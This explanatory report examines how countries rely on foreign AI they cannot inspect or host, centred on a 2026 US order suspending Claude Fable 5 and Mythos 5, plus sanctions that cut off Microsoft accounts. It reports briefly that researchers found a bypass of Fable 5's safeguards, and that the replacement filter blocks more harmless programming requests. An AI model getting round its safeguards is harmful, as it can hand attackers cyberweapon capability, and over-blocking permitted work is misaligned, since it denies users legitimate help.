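# Whose control matters when countries rely on AI they cannot inspect or host

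## How a country comes to rely on AI it does not control

Large AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write text and software, and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, train the most capable models of their time, called frontier models. Most other countries use these models remotely. A student in Lisbon types a question, a data centre abroad computes the answer, and a company in California decides which version of the model is used. The company that trains a model and sells or gives access to it is its provider. The government whose law binds the provider is the home government, and a country whose state, firms or people use the foreign model is the deploying country.

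A country's reliance on AI it does not control grows with each purchase. Developing a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so a ministry, university or bank that wants one rents it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for political leaders, describes how this can leave governments locked into systems that have become too expensive and too politically difficult to replace.

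### The parts of a deployed system

AI models run on specialised chips, and countries have little choice of supplier. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to one American chip designer, Nvidia. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and new factories take years to build. Governments can act faster, but mainly on new deliveries. An export control, which requires a government licence before a technology goes abroad, can halt shipments the day it takes effect, while chips already installed can keep running. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's first supercomputer was delayed because US export controls held up the Nvidia chips.

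The data centre houses the chips and supplies them with power, cooling and a network. Building one usually takes a year or more, although Meinhardt and colleagues say that a standard design sold by Nvidia can sometimes be running within 90 days. The operator is often a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft rather than the model's provider, and it can disconnect a customer in minutes.

The model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are stored on those machines. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training new weights from scratch takes weeks or months, but further training to change the model's tone or its answers on political questions takes less time. Once the new weights are ready, the provider can swap them in within hours, and users still see the same name and text box.

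Safety filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that screen requests and answers and block what the provider prohibits, such as help with making weapons. The provider can tighten or loosen them in hours without changing the model's weights. Some cloud companies add their own filters and let customers adjust them.

The system prompt is the quickest part to change. It contains standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that the operator of a service places before every conversation, such as which tone to take, which subjects to avoid, and which documents to rely on. The provider writes the system prompt for its own app, but a bank that builds a chatbot on a rented model writes its own. Editing a few lines changes every conversation that starts afterwards.

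Usage rules are legal terms that set out who may use the model and for what. The provider can change them whenever its contracts allow, usually after a notice period, and can enforce them immediately by closing an account. The provider also sets the update schedule, which determines when new versions are introduced and old ones withdrawn, though a customer can ask for more time. A new version can also affect what the customer controls, since a system prompt that worked well with the old weights may work differently with the new ones.

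### Stopping, changing and inspecting

Who holds these parts depends mainly on how the provider releases the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on machines that the provider or its cloud partner runs, and users reach it over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them under its licence. A ministry with its own copy chooses its own filters and installs a new version only when it wants to. It still needs chips that almost certainly come from abroad, and it depends on the provider for the next generation of the model. It may also give up some capability, since the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, judges in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) that relying on foreign open models is significantly better than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but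 it counts both as dependence.

Arguments about dependence often fail to distinguish three powers: to stop a system, to change it and to inspect it. The power to stop a system gets most of the attention. When the US government cut off access to Anthropic's newest Claude models in June 2026, the reaction abroad centred on fear of an American "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held that month. Unlike a shutdown, which is obvious, a change can go unnoticed for weeks because the service still works and only the content of some answers differs.

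Inspecting a model means looking at its weights, filters, system prompt and training records. Without that access, outsiders can only run black-box tests, in which they send the model questions and study its answers. These tests can show that the answers have changed, but seldom who changed what, or why.

Holding one of these powers does not bring the others. A home government can order a provider to switch off a model whose workings its officials have never examined. A regulator may have the right to examine a model but no means of altering it. A ministry that writes the system prompt can change the model's answers but cannot stop the provider from replacing the weights. Downloading open weights gives the holder all three powers over that copy, though an inspector can learn little about the training data from the weights unless the provider also publishes its training records. The provider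 cannot recall the copy if a dangerous flaw turns up.

### Five parties and one benefits chatbot

Suppose a social affairs ministry launches a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim and helps them fill in the forms. This matters because, as the Tony Blair Institute notes, an algorithm in public administration can determine who receives services and when. The ministry writes the system prompt and supplies the benefit rules. The answers come from a model that an American company trained and that runs in an American cloud company's data centre. Five parties then have some claim to control.

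| Party | Stop it | Change its answers | Inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes, by closing the account or withdrawing the model | Yes, through weights, filters and updates | Yes, apart from the ministry's own systems |
| Cloud host | Yes, by cutting off the servers | Rarely, through filters of its own | Machines and traffic, within its contracts |
| Home government | Yes, by an order to either company | Indirectly, by law or pressure | Whatever it can compel the companies to hand over |
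| Deploying government | Its own service only | Partly, through the system prompt and its documents | Black-box tests, and whatever the contract grants |
| Local users | No, they can only stop asking | No | Their own conversations |

The ministry's and the provider's claims can conflict without anyone breaking a contract. Suppose the provider withdraws the version that the ministry tested. The new version gives more cautious answers on legal matters, so more disabled applicants get advice to consult a lawyer before they apply, and some of them give up. The minister has to answer for this in parliament, although nobody in the ministry has edited any text and the provider has done only what its terms allow.

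Laws on data can conflict. For example, an American investigator might order the cloud host to hand over conversations with claimants that the deploying country's privacy law forbids it to share. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain that several countries, including the United States and China, have laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data wherever it is stored. They list three governments that may assert authority over the same data centre: those of the country where it stands, the country where its operator is headquartered and the country whose people's data it holds. They add that asserting authority does not guarantee control, which depends on the government's power to enforce its demands, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

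The claimants can also have interests that conflict with their own government's. If the ministry instructs the chatbot never to mention the right of appeal, the government is harming its own citizens. The provider's usage rules might forbid such deception, in which case a foreign company's power over the system would protect local users from their own state. This is one reason to distinguish national control from control by the people affected.

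### Where the computing power is

The number of countries in the ministry's position depends on how we define a country's own computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes three definitions: the data centres are on the country's territory, its firms own them, or the chips come from its firms.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and about 18% is in all other countries combined. Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford had earlier counted the sites where nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies rent out computing power. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 sites with chips suited to AI, in only 33 countries. Of these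 countries, 24 had hardware fit for training models, and the other nine could only run finished ones. Brazil was the only country in South America with any such site, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The count left out smaller local cloud companies, so some countries have more such sites than it shows.

US companies run 87 of the 132 sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 of the sites are in the United States, so American firms must run at least 61 in other countries. If a country needs sites on its own soil run by its own companies, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass the Oxford researchers' test.

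Richardson and colleagues found a similar pattern in public records on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value, and 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI purpose. These figures are rough because the study used investment as a proxy for computing power and many sources gave few details. The 48% may also be too low, because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. US companies operated three-quarters of the remaining projects by value.

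Even ownership is a weak guide to what a government can do. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) traced which parts of the AI supply chain a country's companies own and which are carried out on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Switzerland's territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov write that neither kind of link "alone establishes government control".

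Hardly any country qualifies on the third reading, which is based on the nationality of the chip companies. Even the United States depends on a chip manufacturer in Taiwan.

Countries at very different income levels now depend on these suppliers. Chatham House notes that leading British universities can use ChatGPT Edu, which the American company OpenAI designed for higher education. In Ecuador, the telecoms operator Telconet has installed an Nvidia-based computing centre for local uses such as urban safety, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI has also signed partnerships under its Stargate data-centre programme with the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway.

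Governments have responded by backing their own AI projects. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Many of them buy from the companies they are meant to make countries less dependent on. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as "sovereign" and concluded that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" the dependence.

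### What "AI sovereignty" means

The goal of these projects is called AI sovereignty, and three of the institutions that write most about it define it differently.

Stanford HAI defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to act deliberately and decide independently how people develop, use and govern AI within its jurisdiction, and sometimes beyond it. Its researchers distinguish a "harder" version, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which the state keeps some leverage over suppliers it still needs. They consider the hard version unaffordable for most countries and warn that the soft one can create a false sense of security, because the suppliers remain in the stronger position.

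*Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Brookings Institution in Washington, treats sovereignty as any strategy that strengthens a country's ability to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure. It recommends "managed interdependence", which means mapping dependencies layer by layer, buying from several suppliers and insisting on technical standards that make it easier to switch. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings. Tanner and colleagues state that no donation influenced their findings, but their advice would allow those companies to keep selling.

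Chatham House considers a country sovereign in AI if it can "influence, develop and deploy" AI in line with its national interests. This definition allows approaches that the stricter one would exclude, such as aligning with the United States or China. Chatham House recommends that approach and three others: specialising in one part of the supply chain, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several countries.

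All three institutions think complete self-sufficiency is unattainable for nearly every country, but they disagree about who is strong enough to pursue a large degree of it. Tanner and colleagues rank the European Union beside the United States and China as a leader across most of the supply chain, whereas Chatham House discusses the EU and its members among the middle powers, which cannot compete with the United States and China.

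The US government, the most important home government, has its own definition of sovereign AI. In *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, consensusdrift recounts that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios addressed other governments at a summit in India in February 2026. He told them they could have sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control" by adopting American technology while their own companies caught up. His offer dealt with where the equipment would be and who would own it, but left open who would decide on the next export licence or the next version of the model.

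These definitions mostly treat the state as the party that should be in control. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI under state control can become a tool of digital authoritarianism. Stanford HAI points to a different tradition, Māori data governance, which rests on guardianship and community consent, so neither a company nor a ministry can decide alone.

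## The 2026 US order that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Four months after Kratsios made that offer, the US government forced Anthropic, an American company, to withdraw its two newest AI models from every customer in the world. The shutdown lasted 19 days. Officials only had to write to Anthropic, and did not need to deal with or even identify the people and organisations abroad that used the models.

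### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

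At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond, according to Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (2026). It disabled both models for all customers within hours.

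The order applied to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A French engineer working in Ohio lost access, and so did some of Anthropic's own staff. The company said that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. To cut off only foreign nationals, it would have had to establish the legal status of every user of a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

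Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

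A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Glasswing members outside the United States had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply them, but said it was still coordinating the timing with the government.

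Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to settle the dispute. Anthropic admits that this filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one. The company also promised the US government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about weaknesses in its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Users abroad, such as a programmer in Nairobi, lost the model on 12 June and regained a stricter version on 1 July, on terms agreed between Anthropic and the US government.

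### Competing accounts of the reason

Both sides agree that someone had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The report came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass gave users something close to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an unnamed official likewise says that the administration had first sought a pause. The official said the model had to stay locked down until US security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which might happen within weeks.

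Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Lutnick's letter contained no details of the concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company later reported that several less capable models, including older Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release.

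Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and it ran the comparison tests itself. But its claims are specific, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The government has offered much less to support its decision. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. Unless the government publishes that evaluation, outsiders cannot judge whether the weakness justified a worldwide shutdown.

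Another explanation involves a South Korean telecoms company. Citing the Washington Post, The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. When Anthropic took several days to name them, officials began to review export controls. They later found that the longer list included a Korean operator they suspected of links with China.

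Wired identified the operator as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, and the company did so immediately, before anyone had threatened export controls. SK Telecom denies any ties to China, where it employed seven people in 2024. The suspicion, however, concerned its parent, SK Group, which has large Chinese interests. SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had received Mythos in the same expansion.

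Both explanations may be partly right. Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence, which fits a worry about China better than one about a faulty filter. Yet Anthropic regained its licence-free status after building a better filter, and its spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in the talks about the controls, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Whatever part it played in the June order, the SK Telecom episode shows that an informal request was enough to end a foreign company's access.

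### How export law reached a chatbot

The US government's power to control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through regulations, usually by listing the items that need a licence. But the bureau can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular kind of transaction now needs one. An "is informed" letter like this takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the bureau has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

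Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave concern about this risk a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

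The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, under which a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil has legally exported it to that person's home country. The rule suits a laboratory where a visiting engineer reads secret blueprints, and it also suits the Anthropic employees who handle the model weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

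It is much less clear that someone who only chats with a hosted model has received an export, since the weights never leave the provider's machines. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

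Government lawyers could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can leak some of the technology even if the weights never move. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs in machine-readable form, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a conversation with a model a controlled release.

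Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which some individual answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch them. The company and the government disagreed about whether the filters were reliable enough to do so.

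Members of Congress from both parties also questioned the procedure. On 18 June, four of them asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had used and whether it had followed the consultation process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At the July hearing, Kessler said that no other department had carried out a review and that "is informed" letters do not require one.

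Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order on 23 June. The company is American, but the order covered some of its developers because they are Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order and said it would seek a temporary halt to enforcement. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. The government had not responded by 24 June. It lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge with nothing to halt. It is unclear whether the case has gone any further.

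The weakness of the legal case made little practical difference to users abroad. Anthropic publicly disputed the order but obeyed it the same evening. Few companies facing criminal penalties would do otherwise, and a court would probably have taken longer to rule than the shutdown lasted.

### What users lost

Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors kept working. A hospital or bank that had built a service on an earlier Claude model would have noticed nothing. For 19 days, users lost the advantage that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had over the next best model available to them. Key judged the disruption minimal because Fable 5 had been out for only a few days, too short for most organisations to come to depend on it.

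The best-documented loss outside the US was in safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web. It had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The order was meant to reduce a security risk, but it interrupted an allied government's work on the same risk.

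The order seems to have delayed access to Mythos that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not yet have. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost Mythos days after Anthropic offered it access in early June. But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* shows that ENISA was still negotiating the terms of that offer.

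British banks were in a similar position. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in late May that they had still not received Mythos to check their systems. *Japan, US tackle AI cyberthreats as megabanks prepare to access Mythos* (Sakamaki, 2026) reports that three large Japanese banks were due to get the earlier Mythos Preview by the end of May. The June order did not name Mythos Preview.

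Nobody appears to have measured the damage from the shutdown, in Britain or anywhere else, and claims of wider harm came without numbers. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* makes much the same claim about hospitals, financial firms and government researchers, but names no hospital and gives no count of cancelled work or delayed patients. Legion called its own harm "existential" in a complaint written to persuade a judge.

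The interruption was short and the product was three days old, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a government withdrew a model that a health service had used for two years. But it shows that a cut-off can come without warning and apply to allies and adversaries alike.

### How allied leaders reacted

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of this. Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States and its respected testing institute did not help. The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, treated the episode as a matter of defence, since the most capable models are now used in drones and cyber security. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain's policy for putting safety rules ahead of building competitive AI, according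 to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days after the order. According to Silicon Canals' *The Anthropic shutdown was triggered by a single Amazon safety flag*, President Emmanuel Macron warned that an overnight cut-off would hurt both European economies and the American companies that sell to them. He also promoted guaranteed access for trusted partners. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, shared the concern that Washington could end access at any time. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and spoke of "model risk", the danger that critical infrastructure comes to depend on one provider.

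Carney's comparison suggests a different remedy from Macron's. If the problem is reliance on a single provider, a country can reduce it by keeping a second model ready, even another American one. An American backup would have worked in June, when OpenAI's and Google's models stayed online, but it would not help against an order covering every American provider, which is closer to what Macron feared.

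Other European politicians wanted models of their own. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and argued that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain. The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory", according to Newswav's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*.

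The Commission also opened talks with the White House about restoring access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Until then, Europe had negotiated and contracted with Anthropic, which was willing to supply the model but could no longer do so lawfully. In the same weeks, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement for securing the supply of chips and minerals, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). By joining, they tied themselves more closely to American supply chains despite their anger at the cut-off.

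### Models that foreigners could not get in the first place

Users abroad can also lack access to a model that nobody has shut down. In April 2026, two months before the order, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The first recipients were mainly American companies, which used it to repair their software. The European Commission asked for access for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

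At first, withholding the model was Anthropic's own decision. By late May, it was harder to tell whether the company or the US government was refusing access. Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to share the model with British banks but that the matter had been "caught up in the process with the US administration". A company's caution and a government's objection look the same to a bank waiting for the model, but the bank would need to lobby different people in each case.

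OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It had shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand, and on 26 June it gave access to a small group whose members it had disclosed to the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says that the group had about 20 members and that the government had approved them. In its launch announcement, OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, security teams and partners abroad, and said that it should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model more widely in early July, according to DW.

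OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. It agreed two weeks after the June order to Anthropic, which might suggest that it wanted to avoid a similar letter. However, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a source, the company had been working with officials on the launch since before the order. OpenAI may have been cooperating already and also wanted to avoid a letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

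A delayed launch attracts less protest than a shutdown because it interrupts no existing service, but it can still matter. If a new model finds software flaws faster than people can, organisations that receive it first can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools, while the others remain exposed for longer. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former European Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution creates a bottleneck that could weaken Europe's technological sovereignty.

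### The security case for restricting access

A government has good reasons to want such a bottleneck for a while. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. No company has yet built safeguards that cannot be bypassed, as Anthropic concedes. If someone finds a serious way around them, the number of potential attackers could rise very quickly, while hospitals and power companies may take months to update their systems.

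Stopping a hosted model is also one of the few emergency measures that can be undone. The government can restore access within days if the danger turns out to be small, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This favours acting early on incomplete evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should have the power to block models that present unacceptable risks. He wanted outside assessments first and protection against arbitrary or political decisions.

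Most critics accepted that aim but objected to the method. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the order sorted people by nationality rather than threat. As written, it let an American criminal use Fable 5 but excluded a French expert defending a power grid. About 100 security professionals also argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, attackers could use other tools, and the order mainly deprived defenders of a useful one.

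Chatham House adds that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that any government, including the American one, must rely on in a crisis. The security argument therefore supports temporary restrictions and careful vetting of users better than it supports a blanket ban on foreigners. Under a vetting system, someone would still have to decide who draws up the list of approved users and whether an allied government can appeal.

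### An unpublished framework and its trusted partners

The US government had begun to build such a system before the June letter. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

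Participation under the order is voluntary, and the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The two are formally compatible because the order does not change departments' existing powers under other laws. A developer that reads only the order would therefore overestimate how free it is to refuse.

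The order mentions neither allied governments nor foreign testing institutes. The stated purpose of the trusted partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. If a foreign institute qualified as a partner, it could wait up to 30 days while American officials examined the model. Otherwise, it might not see the model until the public did, or might never see it if the provider restricted the release.

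Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and showed it to companies at a White House meeting on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would know the details. Some of its contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), developers would limit their own employees' access during the 30-day review, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would share the review.

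Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The European Commission declined to comment, and the British government did not reply. A finance ministry in an allied country therefore could not find out from any public document whether it would be eligible for early access, what it would have to promise, or who would decide. In July, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, had asked for strategic partners to help set the standards, so that the standards would not be "something that gets imposed".

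The White House has also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. A source told CNBC that the programme would let the White House decide which companies may use new models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, objected to this slower, more controlled approach. On the day Gold Eagle launched, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. Sacks warned that other countries would not follow American rules.

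Some foreign bodies got access in the following months. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5, about three months after Anthropic's offer. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received the newer GPT-6 Astra. The US government was evidently not blocking all European access to advanced models, and the two companies' different offers suggest providers still had some choice.

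By then, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not have it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute did not receive it for testing before the launch, although similar American organisations did. No export control was in force this time. The reports attribute the decision to Anthropic and leave its reasons unclear.

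Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the omission "just the start of what is to come", in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. McBride expects Washington to guard its lead in AI as a security asset and thinks Britain cannot count on its institute keeping privileged access for more than two years. The Commission has been working with ENISA on a secure European testing platform, due by the end of 2026. The platform would address one American objection, that foreign users might not keep shared models safe, but the companies would still have to agree to supply them.

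## Sanctions at the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

The June order against Anthropic named two AI models and cut off everyone who used them. Sanctions, which are legal bans on dealing with particular people, organisations or countries, target the customer instead. In 2025 two customers lost their Microsoft email after being sanctioned. The United States had sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and the European Union had sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner.

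### How a listing reaches an online account

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American sanctions list. Once it adds a name, American people and companies may not supply that person with money, goods or services without a licence. Violators risk up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. OFAC can also issue general licences, which let anyone carry on a stated kind of business despite a listing. OFAC's *Counter Narcotics Designations; International Criminal Court-related Designations* announced several for the ICC judges it listed in June 2025, including one for winding down existing dealings.

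The provider's lawyers then have to decide what the ban means for each account. The answer is fairly clear if a listed person pays for a personal subscription. It is harder when an unlisted employer pays for hundreds of accounts and a listed employee uses one, because the provider could be serving either the employer or the employee. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025) gave little help at first. They took effect in July of that year and deferred a fuller set of rules, possibly with more definitions and guidance. Zoé Paris, of an alliance of civil society groups that supports the court, told Justice Info that people there ask themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean.

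A provider risks prosecution if it reads the ban too narrowly, but loses a few subscriptions if it reads it too broadly. Many companies therefore cut off more services than the law requires, which lawyers call over-compliance. The customer may never learn whether the law required the cutoff or the company was being cautious.

### The prosecutor's email and the judges' accounts

On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on ICC officials. He objected to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis and to its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan could no longer use his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

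The news agency said that Microsoft had blocked the account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company's actions had not involved "the cessation of services to the ICC". But a Microsoft spokesperson had already told heise online that the company was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official" from its services (*Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*).

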